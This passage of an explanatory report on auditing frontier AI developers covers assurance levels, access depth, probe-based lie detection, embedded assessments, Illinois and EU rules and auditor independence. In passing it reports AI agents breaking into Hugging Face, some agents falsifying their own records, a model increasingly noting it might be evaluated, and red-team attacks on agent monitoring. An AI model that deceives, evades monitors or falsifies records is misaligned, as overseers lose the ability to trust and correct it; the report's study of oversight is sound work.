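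A developer usually has many versions of its models. The public version may be well guarded while staff use one with fewer restrictions, so an auditor who finds the public version safe learns little about the other. The developer may also relax a filter or connect the model to a new tool the week after the audit. Components that are safe on their own can be unsafe when combined. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may comply with them as part of an agent that splits a job into small steps. A company with a well-protected product may also secure its model weights poorly, and a thief who stole them could bypass the product's safeguards altogether. Thieves have already taken AI research secrets from at least two frontier developers.

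Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine a company's computing hardware and governance as well as its models. Records of how the company uses its chips can reveal a large training run or an internal deployment that the company didn't disclose. Governance includes who can overrule the safety team and whether staff cut corners when a launch is near.

This is a good argument, but a verdict on a whole company can also mislead, because a good overall impression may hide one dangerous product. The auditor still needs to report on each important model separately and list what it did not examine. Several of the paper's many authors work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI, which would gain work if governments and companies followed its advice.

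### Four levels of assurance

Two auditors can reach the same conclusion after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate how much confidence a conclusion deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor may conclude | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system through an API, with filters on or off; a few internal documents | The system has no glaring problems | Hidden abilities, other systems, anything the company conceals |
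| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; safety cases, decision records, staff interviews | The company's tests hold up, and it followed its release process in the cases sampled | Problems outside the sample, sustained concealment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any process or decision | The company has no undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
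| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Several audit teams, short-notice inspections, tamper-evident records | The company is keeping to agreed limits even if it wants to cheat | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

The biggest difference is between AAL-2 and AAL-3. Auditors at AAL-1 and AAL-2 can catch mistakes and sloppy work, but they assume the company is not deliberately deceiving them. At AAL-1, they take most of what it tells them at face value.

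Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. That group might include, for example, any company that had produced a system within three months of the state of the art in the previous year. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by the middle of the year. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if heavy investment began soon. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first AAL-1 audits.

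The recommendation is sensible because nobody can yet carry out audits at the higher levels. But the best audit available would probably miss a determined fraud, so a company that passes at AAL-2 should not advertise the result as proof of its honesty.

Cost is a weak objection to audits at these levels. Brundage and colleagues very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, while the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. Even for a company at the $500 million revenue threshold in the state laws, a $1 million audit would cost only 0.2% of its annual revenue.

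### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. Each layer turns its input into a set of numbers, called activations, which become the next layer's input. At the end, the model gives every possible next word a score, called a logit, and these scores determine the probability of each word.

An auditor with black-box access can send requests and read the answers. Grey-box access adds some intermediate values, such as logits or the activations of certain layers. White-box access covers the whole model, including the weights, so the auditor can trace how the model produced an answer or retrain it to uncover hidden behavior. These definitions vary slightly. Brundage and colleagues, for instance, include logits at AAL-1, although they otherwise describe access at that level as black-box.

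All three terms describe access to the model, but an auditor also needs access to the company. An auditor with the full weights would still not know whether executives had seen a failed test before approving a release. To find that out, the auditor would need emails, meeting minutes and interviews, and might not need the model at all.

### What access, data and computing power buy

Auditors usually want deeper access to models, and companies usually resist. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how much difference deeper access makes. They simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, on three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and how large it was. The probe's size represented the auditor's computing capacity. They ran each combination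 64 times.

| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe size (parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate how differently a model treats two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4 to 100 per estimate | 500 to 200,000 |
| Detect responses the developer has swapped | 1,500 small classifiers | 1 to 1,400 per model | 500 to 100,000 |
| Detect lies by a language model | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100 to 3,000 per model | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

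In the first task, the probe estimated a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. If a lender's model approved 60% of one group and 45% of the other, the gap would be 0.15. Deeper access reduced the average error by only 0.01 to 0.03. A larger probe reduced the error by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries, and more queries reduced it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. This makes sense because the gap is calculated from the model's outputs, so an auditor who sees enough of them has nearly all the information needed to estimate it.

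In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered the auditor's queries with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rate a randomly chosen swapped response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

A probe given only the model's predictions scored about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. Adding the logit raised the score by 0.08 on average. Adding the hidden layer nearest the output raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the layer nearest the input by 0.05. With full access, the average was still only about 0.69. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, but a larger probe rarely helped.

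For the third task, Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which a language model was told either to answer truthfully or to deceive, then asked whether a statement was true. They counted a wrong answer as a lie only if the model otherwise got that statement right. They gave the probe the question and the reply but not the instruction. The probe's average scores, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, were as follows.

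| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One hidden layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer helped slightly more than having 30 times as many transcripts. Each additional layer added at most 0.01. With 3,000 transcripts, making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

An auditor can sometimes make up for limited access with other resources, depending on what it is checking. More queries and a larger probe can replace deeper access when the auditor is measuring a fairness gap, but no number of queries can make up for the missing access if it is looking for swapped responses and sees only predictions. In lie detection, extra transcripts made up for most of the missing access, except with Mistral, where extra data could fully replace the hidden layers.

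Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing capacity together for each purpose of an audit. This also gives developers and auditors room to negotiate. A developer that will not open its whole model might offer one layer and several thousand transcripts, and for some questions the auditor would lose very little by accepting. But the auditor should test whether that access is enough for the model in question. The probes scored 0.78 on Mistral and 0.91 on Gemma when they used only the text of replies, so access that is adequate for one model may be too little for another.

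The lie detectors also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not seen in training. With full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one test, pressure from a harmful request led models to choose a different answer from their usual one, and the probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, no better than guessing. Training on more transcripts often slightly worsened performance on new kinds of lie, perhaps because the probes learned peculiarities of the training examples.

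### What the simulations leave out

The classifiers in the first two tasks took five numbers as input and had three small hidden layers. They can illustrate why an auditor might need to see inside a model, but they are so much simpler than a frontier model that the sizes of the effects may not carry over. The four language models are more realistic, but Goyal and colleagues tested them on only one task, with benchmark transcripts instead of records of real use.

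The researchers also knew the right answer in every case, which they needed to train and score the probes. A real auditor does not know which of a model's replies are lies. Some of the published comparisons use the best of the 64 runs, and an auditor without the answers could not tell which run that was. But the probes are only one auditing method, and a better one might achieve more with the same access.

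The biggest gap in the experiments is that they don't involve a real company. In the second task the dishonest developer follows a fixed rule, whereas a real one could choose which documents to hand over, coach its staff or leave a model off the list. Goyal and colleagues suggest extending the method to resources such as internal documents and usage logs. Until someone does, their results can help auditors decide how far to look inside a model, but not how much access they need to the developer's staff.

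### Assessors who work inside the company

One way to get that access is to embed independent evaluators with the developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes arrangements that give evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as an employee has, usually in the developer's offices. Regulators in other industries already work like this. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear plant, and American bank supervisors keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets.

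In March 2026, a METR researcher spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI agents. This was the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. METR judged that an outsider without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure would probably have missed some of the weaknesses the researcher found. Anthropic fixed one fault within 24 hours of METR identifying it.

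The pilot shows that the method can find real problems quickly, but it was very small. METR's published account does not mention whether METR examined how staff respond to the monitoring system's alerts, and it describes no procedure to follow if Anthropic had declined to fix the faults. A second embedded assessment, at OpenAI that summer, investigated an incident that had already happened. The chief executives of both companies have since committed to hosting embedded evaluators, and Anthropic's chief executive has promised them ongoing access.

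Charnock and colleagues recommend that these assessments begin with the risks of internal AI use. Evaluators would check whether the company's monitoring catches harmful behaviour by its agents, whether agents can get around limits on their actions, and whether models stay aligned during training and use. Alignment is hard to judge from a finished model, because bad behaviour can appear during training and later become invisible. For example, during one stage of training, the share of cases in which OpenAI's o3 mentioned that it might be under evaluation rose from 2% to more than 20%.

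The evaluators would have the same access as employees who do similar work, and the company would have to explain why it refused any request. The evaluators would test the systems directly, conduct interviews and review documents. Each source helps check the others. For example, interviews may show that engineers have never heard of a review described in a policy.

An assessment can last for a fixed period, continue until the evaluators have answered their questions, or have no end date. A fixed period is easier to plan, but the evaluators may run out of time just as they find something. Charnock and colleagues prefer continuous assessment because developers change their models and tools often, so findings soon go out of date. For companies that cannot yet manage this, they suggest regular reviews, with extra ones after a serious incident or a major change. They also consider unannounced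 visits, which are normal in food and drug manufacturing. These give the company no time to prepare for inspection, although the company may need some notice to arrange secure access.

Evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, and the company would publish a response explaining which recommendations it accepts and when it will act on them. A named senior employee would be responsible for that response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or a similar oversight body. Charnock and colleagues want the worst cases to go to a government body eventually if the board fails to act, but they recognise that companies may not agree to this while assessments are voluntary. Without that last step, publicity is the evaluators' only remedy if the company ignores a danger they find.

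### What Illinois and the European Union require

In July 2026, Illinois enacted the first state law that requires audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, notes that California and New York have no similar requirement and that only the Illinois attorney general can enforce the act.

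The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies to large frontier developers, which it defines by the same compute and revenue thresholds that California uses. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to perform an independent audit. A company that meets the thresholds after that date has 90 days before the duty begins. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

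The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act. That section requires the developer to write, publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, summarize for the state its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The audit does not cover the separate duty to report serious incidents to the state.

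The auditor may see "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the company has published. In its report, the auditor must state whether the company has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also explain what information it reviewed and how.

The act does not set a minimum length for the audit or expressly require the auditor to test a model or interview anyone. Its wording on materials could let an auditor ask for a great deal, but a less conscientious auditor might read documents for a few weeks and sign, which would give the public roughly the limited assurance of AAL-1. The duty to have a framework also starts on 1 January 2028, so an auditor working early that year would have little conduct under the act to examine.

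The EU's rule mainly covers models. Its code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A developer is exempt if it has already shown that the model is as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The code's examples of adequate access go well beyond black-box testing and include activations, logits and the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

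The EU duty to arrange evaluations depends on the model and its risks, whereas Illinois requires an audit every year. The EU duty also does not require anyone to check whether the company as a whole follows its framework. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the EU's code of practice as voluntary. Developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

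A developer covered by both the Illinois and EU rules would face two different checks. The Illinois auditor could discover that the company had skipped a safety review but might never test the model. The EU evaluator could find that the model was dangerous without learning about the skipped review, and neither rule requires the two to share their findings.

### Whether an audit can find that a framework is too weak

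Suppose one developer's framework requires its model to refuse at least 60% of dangerous requests before release, and another's requires 99.9%. The first company's model refuses 61% and the second's refuses 99.5%. If an auditor checks each company against its own framework, the first passes and the second fails, even though the second's model is far safer. A company could therefore pass the audit by lowering its target.

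An audit of this kind can detect only a few obvious weaknesses in a framework. SB 315 lists ten topics that a framework must address, so an auditor could report that the company had left one out or had made misleading statements about its risks. But the act, like California's, leaves each developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. It provides for the auditor to recommend ways to comply better, but does not mention recommendations about whether the thresholds are right.

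Safety engineering has a tradition of broader assessment. Under the *Code of practice for independent safety assessors (ISAs)* from the IET, a British engineering institution, an assessor judges whether a system's safety requirements are "appropriate and adequate" as well as whether the system meets them. Brundage and colleagues similarly want auditors to compare a company's practices with regulations and industry best practice, and to choose their own measures instead of accepting the company's.

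The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) offers a starting point for such a comparison. Its signatories recognise that appropriate measures will often mean adopting at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out systemic risk. An auditor could apply that test to the first company above by comparing its measures with those of the second.

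The objection to this wider role is that auditors would end up deciding how much danger the public must accept, which is a job for a legislature. Auditors can avoid most of that problem by reporting comparisons and leaving the verdict to others. An auditor might find that a company's threshold was the weakest of the five it had seen, or that the company had no evidence for the figure it chose. It could report either finding without judging how many deaths are tolerable. But someone with authority over the company would then have to act on the finding, and SB 315 does not direct anyone to change a weak threshold.

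### Trade secrets, security and scarce auditors

Developers worry that auditors will pass their secrets to competitors, and deeper access exposes more of those secrets. An embedded evaluator may also overhear information unrelated to the assessment. Charnock and colleagues propose giving evaluators company laptops and limited permissions, supervising them, checking any notes they take off site, and making them wait before taking a job with a rival. Courts already handle a similar problem in patent cases, where experts read the other side's source code on a secure computer and may not take copies away. With strong enough rules, an evaluator could be less of a risk than an employee, who may be free to join a competitor directly.

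SB 315 permits many of these precautions, including bans on copying and note-taking. But an auditor who isn't allowed to take notes will struggle to support a finding that the company disputes, so a developer should have to show why a particular restriction is necessary.

An auditor's access can give attackers another way in. A thief who steals a remote evaluator's password, for example, might copy the weights or tamper with the safeguards. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) sets out the risks of outside access, their severity and possible controls, though it does not present the list as complete. Working on site removes some of this danger because the evaluator can use the company's own machines without connecting over the internet. Security is therefore a good reason to have auditors work on site rather than deny them access to the systems altogether. Black-box access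 also carries risks. Goyal and colleagues point out that people have used ordinary APIs to extract training data and copy a model's abilities.

Companies also fear what auditors might find. A court once ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach, and an AI developer could face the same demand. Companies can avoid this legal risk by refusing voluntary audits, which is one of the better arguments for making audits compulsory.

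The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. Few organisations can do this work, and staff who spend months inside one company cannot test other companies' models during that time. If five developers each hosted a permanent team of six, the work would take 30 full-time specialists. If each developer hosted a team of six for only three months a year, it would take the equivalent of 7.5. Continuous assessment would therefore need four times as many people, which is a serious problem when one person conducted the entire first pilot.

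Standard contracts would save some of the time now spent negotiating each assessment, and a company can appoint someone to help evaluators find what they need. Brundage and colleagues suggest that lead auditors hire specialists, in biosecurity for example, from other organisations. They also propose an accreditation scheme to keep out unqualified auditors if the field grows rapidly. Automation may reduce routine work, but auditors who rely on AI models also have to check the models' work.

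In the meantime, governments and developers should reserve the people qualified to do audits inside a company for questions that nobody can answer from outside, such as whether the company's monitoring covers its own agents. Universities and smaller firms can measure a fairness gap through an API if they have enough queries and computing power.

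## Who appoints and pays auditors, and who controls their reports

The few organisations that can audit a frontier developer depend on it for access, and often for the job. An auditor is independent to the extent that the company can change its findings only by showing it better evidence. A law that requires only an "independent" audit leaves most of this unspecified. The Illinois act, for example, lets each developer hire its own auditor.

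Independence has at least six parts, and any of them can fail while the others hold.

| Part | How it can fail by itself |
|---|---|
| Selection | The company picks the candidate with a reputation for leniency |
| Payment | A regulator picks the auditor, but the company pays only after reading the report |
| Access | The auditor can publish anything, but sees only files the company has chosen |
| Choice of questions | The company answers every question fully, and none of them concerns the worst problem |
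| Control of the text | The auditor finds the problem and the company deletes it |
| Protection from retaliation | The auditor publishes everything and the company never lets it back in |

METR, for instance, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. But when METR (2026) published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

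Researchers who have no contract with a company avoid that kind of approval, but they see much less and may face legal threats. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) notes that terms of service may forbid "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which can deter people from looking for flaws. It proposes a safe harbour, in which the company promises not to take legal action against good-faith researchers who follow its published rules.

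### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence that appointment and payment affect what auditors report comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit, and each plant hired and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Yet plants and auditors told researchers that a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees, about $200, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements.

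In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested an alternative with the state's pollution regulator over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

In the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor from a central pool. The flat fee was 45,000 rupees, which was enough to cover the work. Plants in the old system reported paying an average of 24,000. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were closer to the engineers'.

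The engineers also made surprise visits to plants in the old system and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Many of these false readings were just under the limit. Auditors in the new system were 23 percentage points, or 80%, less likely to report a false reading of this kind. The plants they audited then cut their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the usual spread in readings, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

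Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. Their behaviour therefore depended on the incentives, and replacing dishonest firms with honest ones cannot explain the result.

Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor with a guaranteed fee and no spot checks could still take a bribe, and an auditor that faces spot checks but needs plants to rehire it still gains from being lenient. The plants also had a reason to respond, since the regulator could close them and kept its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit. 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, adds that local conditions helped, because a court was already monitoring pollution regulation, and industry and auditors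 agreed that the old audits were not working.

### How far the result applies to AI

The same conflict of interest arises when an AI developer hires its own auditor. The developer can look for a lenient one, as the plants did, and the auditor knows this. Gujarat's old safeguards failed, so legislators also have reason to doubt that professional standards and the threat of losing a licence would be enough.

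Repeat measurements are a poorer check on AI audits than on pollution audits. Two engineers can sample the same chimney ten days apart with the same equipment and expect similar numbers. There is no comparable instrument for deciding whether a model would deceive its developer, so two honest AI auditors may disagree. If a regulator paid AI auditors for agreeing with a second team, they might learn to report whatever they expected that team to say.

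Spot checks are also less likely to catch an auditor who files few reports. If each false report has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who files ten has an 89% chance of facing at least one check (1 − 0.8¹⁰), while an auditor who files one a year has only a 20% chance that year. Because there are so few frontier developers, a regulator should recheck part of every audit instead of checking only a fifth of the audits.

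In the first year of the Gujarat experiment, 42 firms audited the plants, so once a lottery assigned the auditors, it did not matter much to a firm if one plant disliked it. Only a handful of organisations are qualified to audit AI companies, and a company can refuse access to any of them. An auditor who takes no money from the company can therefore still lose access by displeasing it.

### Six days at OpenAI

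The investigation that followed the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows this kind of dependence. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their working conditions unusually frankly in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both AI safety nonprofits.

The investigators took no fee, but they used about $400,000 worth of free credits for OpenAI's models. The records of what the agents had done were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack, analyse most of them. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, and they found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading. Future investigators should be able to use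 a model from another developer, perhaps an open-weight one running on the company's premises so the records stay there.

OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had already published for such cases. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. That question is reasonable, but its answer could also shift some of the blame away from the company. The agreement excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good the company's own investigation and repairs were. The investigators could therefore establish very little about whether OpenAI had been careless, though they could establish a great deal about what the agents did.

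They also had to ask OpenAI for data because they could not search its systems themselves. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had also closed to its own researchers. The company did let them talk to nine researchers in some depth.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It first supplied about 80 selected records and then about 200 more. To check how complete these were, the investigators tried to trace each message in a random sample of the agents' exchanges to a record. They could trace three of 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI repeated the check on a larger sample and estimated that the records covered roughly 30% of the activity.

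OpenAI invited the investigators back twice, for two days each time, and on the last visit provided about 1,200 records that it had selected with a simple search. The investigators estimated that they then had a little over 90% of the activity on the agents' main message board. They learned only on that visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. A report based on the two planned days would have missed this. OpenAI deserves credit for providing the extra data when nobody could compel it to, but an auditor should have a right to enough information to test whether its evidence is complete.

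OpenAI was less justified in keeping control over the text. The investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information. Their private report quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, limited the public one to 30 direct quotations, and the investigators paraphrased some of the rest. They also negotiated a first-page notice stating that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

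The auditors changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. In a footnote, they say they knew the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their conclusions. The admission is to their credit, but it also shows that auditors who refuse payment can still face pressure when their next investigation depends on a company's goodwill.

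### The October dispute over publication

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence". But Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

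To protect their secrets, the companies were also discussing having employees watch the evaluators work and preventing anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

Anthropic told Reuters that the report did not accurately characterise all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before control their methods, criteria and conclusions and decide what to publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while those firms learn how its models operate. OpenAI said that it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. Its standard practice is to remove confidential information, and evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions.

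Anthropic's distinction is understandable, since a new firm is more likely to misunderstand the systems or reveal something by accident. But a new firm is also least able to resist pressure, because it has no established reputation and wants to be invited back. A right to comment would be enough to correct mistakes.

Reuters saw a contract with wording that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without OpenAI's consent. How much control this gives OpenAI depends on what counts as confidential. If the term covers everything not already public, as OpenAI's right of redaction did in the summer, the company has nearly a veto over any finding worth publishing.

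In September, evaluators issued their own minimum conditions in an open letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton. The letter calls for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation.

### OpenAI's four assessors

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations that would work inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the programme to its commitments under the White House Accord.

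| Assessor | Task | Length | Notable limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Four months | Restrictions on publishing what staff say |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which the model learns from rewards | Not announced | Narrower than METR had proposed |
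| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks | No public results on models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Analysis of models' internal workings during training | Not announced | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* also sets out protocols for dispute resolution, conflict-of-interest disclosure and cooling-off periods. The arrangement is more developed than the one in the summer, and no law required it.

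OpenAI is still in charge of selection. It chose the four organisations, and Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, reports that in many cases OpenAI also approves each member of their teams. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, calls the four good picks but thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work. He cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but a firm that helps engineers repair a training run should not also count as the independent check on that run.

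The loudest complaints are about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

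OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It added that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and seek official statements about things they learned informally. Those are fair answers for a pilot, but they don't help an engineer who wants to report a problem without the company finding out.

METR can set its own priorities for which questions to investigate within the training run OpenAI selected. But Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An audit's main purpose is to check this, so the programme is better described as a set of evaluations, regardless of how deep the access is.

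Apollo's publication terms are better than those of the summer. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but may not request a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removal affects its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This restriction makes some sense, because one engineer's remark may be wrong. If OpenAI refuses to confirm a statement, Apollo may say so publicly.

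Retaliation is the hardest part to assess from outside. OpenAI recently fired three safety researchers, who then said they feared the company was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the technical contact for the outside investigators in the summer. Mowshowitz reports that the stated reason involved sharing information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration. Even if the dismissals were justified, remaining employees may now be more cautious with assessors, who cannot easily tell how much employees are withholding.

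### Telling security redactions from reputational ones

Some redactions protect only the company, but others protect the public. For example, if an auditor finds a way around the monitoring of internal agents, publishing the method before the company fixes the fault would help attackers. Charnock and colleagues recommend giving developers a narrow right to remove sensitive information, while evaluators keep editorial control and flag any removal that matters to their conclusions. Under this arrangement, someone would still have to decide which removals are legitimate.

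A useful test of a redaction is whether the company would remove the same kind of detail from a favourable finding. An auditor might report that a monitor missed 40% of simulated attacks and describe the ones it missed. Publishing the description could help an attacker, but publishing the percentage would mostly embarrass the company. If the company would have published a miss rate of 2%, it should have to publish one of 40%.

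Security redactions should also expire. Once the company has fixed the fault and the auditor has confirmed the fix, the reason for the redaction usually no longer applies. The company would then have to publish the passage or show that it could still help attackers, for instance because other developers have the same weakness.

Trade secrets are harder to handle because they can be commercially valuable and also important for judging risk. In the summer investigation, OpenAI removed some context about how the main model was trained and used, citing intellectual property. A competitor might learn something from the training details, but readers need to know roughly what work a model did inside the company before its agents attacked another company. The auditor should replace such passages with less specific ones, such as "staff used the model to write production code", instead of leaving gaps.

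The company should give a written reason for each removal, and an outside referee with access to both versions should settle disagreements within a fixed number of days. The published report could then list how many passages the company removed for security, for trade secrets and for privacy. Comments on tone and emphasis don't need a referee, because the company can publish its own reply and the auditor only has to correct factual errors.

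### Choosing among the remedies

A pooled fund would stop an auditor's income from depending on one client. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, would help start. But if the companies run the fund, they can withhold money from an auditor they all dislike. Contributions should therefore be compulsory, and no company should have a say in who receives the money.

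If a regulator assigned auditors, companies could no longer shop for a lenient one. The Gujarat results support this remedy more directly than any other, though only as part of the whole package. But a government might send a hostile auditor to a company it disliked and a friendly one to an ally. A lottery among qualified teams would make that harder, if the company could object only on specific grounds, such as a conflict of interest. The lottery would also have to match the auditors' skills to the task, since a biosecurity specialist may be no use for checking agent monitoring.

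Rotation prevents an auditor from growing too close to a client. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission supported compulsory rotation for financial auditors in 2002, but the resulting law left it out. Gujarat's three-year limit shows that rotation is not enough when the next auditor has the same incentives. Rotation also loses what auditors have learned about a client. Until their third visit to OpenAI, the METR and Redwood investigators thought a term in the agents' messages meant a phase of a project, when it was the name of an agent. Replacing part of a team each year would lose less of this knowledge than replacing all of it.

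A right to publish prevents a company from editing an auditor's report, but the company may respond by showing the auditor less. This is a serious problem while audits are voluntary, and the footnote by Wijk and colleagues suggests that auditors already experience it. The right to publish works properly only if auditors also have a legal right to the evidence.

Evaluators can also agree among themselves on the terms they will accept. Charnock and colleagues note that the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of outside evaluators, has endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible. Shared conditions make it harder for a company to play one evaluator off against another, and evaluators can adopt them without waiting for legislation. But a developer can still hire a firm that has not agreed to them, and the conditions could shut out small newcomers if they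 require resources that only established evaluators have.

Government evaluators don't depend on the companies for money or future business, and they can handle classified information. But CAISI and AISI still need the companies' permission. Governments also have their own interests, such as promoting a national industry or using its models for defence, and the US administration has already stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

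Legislators should first make access for auditors compulsory, because every other protection is weaker if the company can end the audit. A regulator could then assign private teams by lottery, pay them from a levy on developers, and let them publish subject to the referee's rulings on redactions. Government evaluators would be well placed to recheck a random part of each audit, as the engineers did in Gujarat, and the private auditors could publish any disagreement with them. The public would then not have to rely on the developer or the government alone for information. This system would take longer to set up than a voluntary pilot, so developers should meanwhile accept the conditions in the evaluators' letter, starting with the right of any employee to speak to an assessor in confidence.

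## What developers must tell the public

Independent audits are still rare, so most of what the public knows about a frontier model comes from documents its developer wrote. These documents serve different purposes, and a reader who confuses them may mistake a promise for a result.

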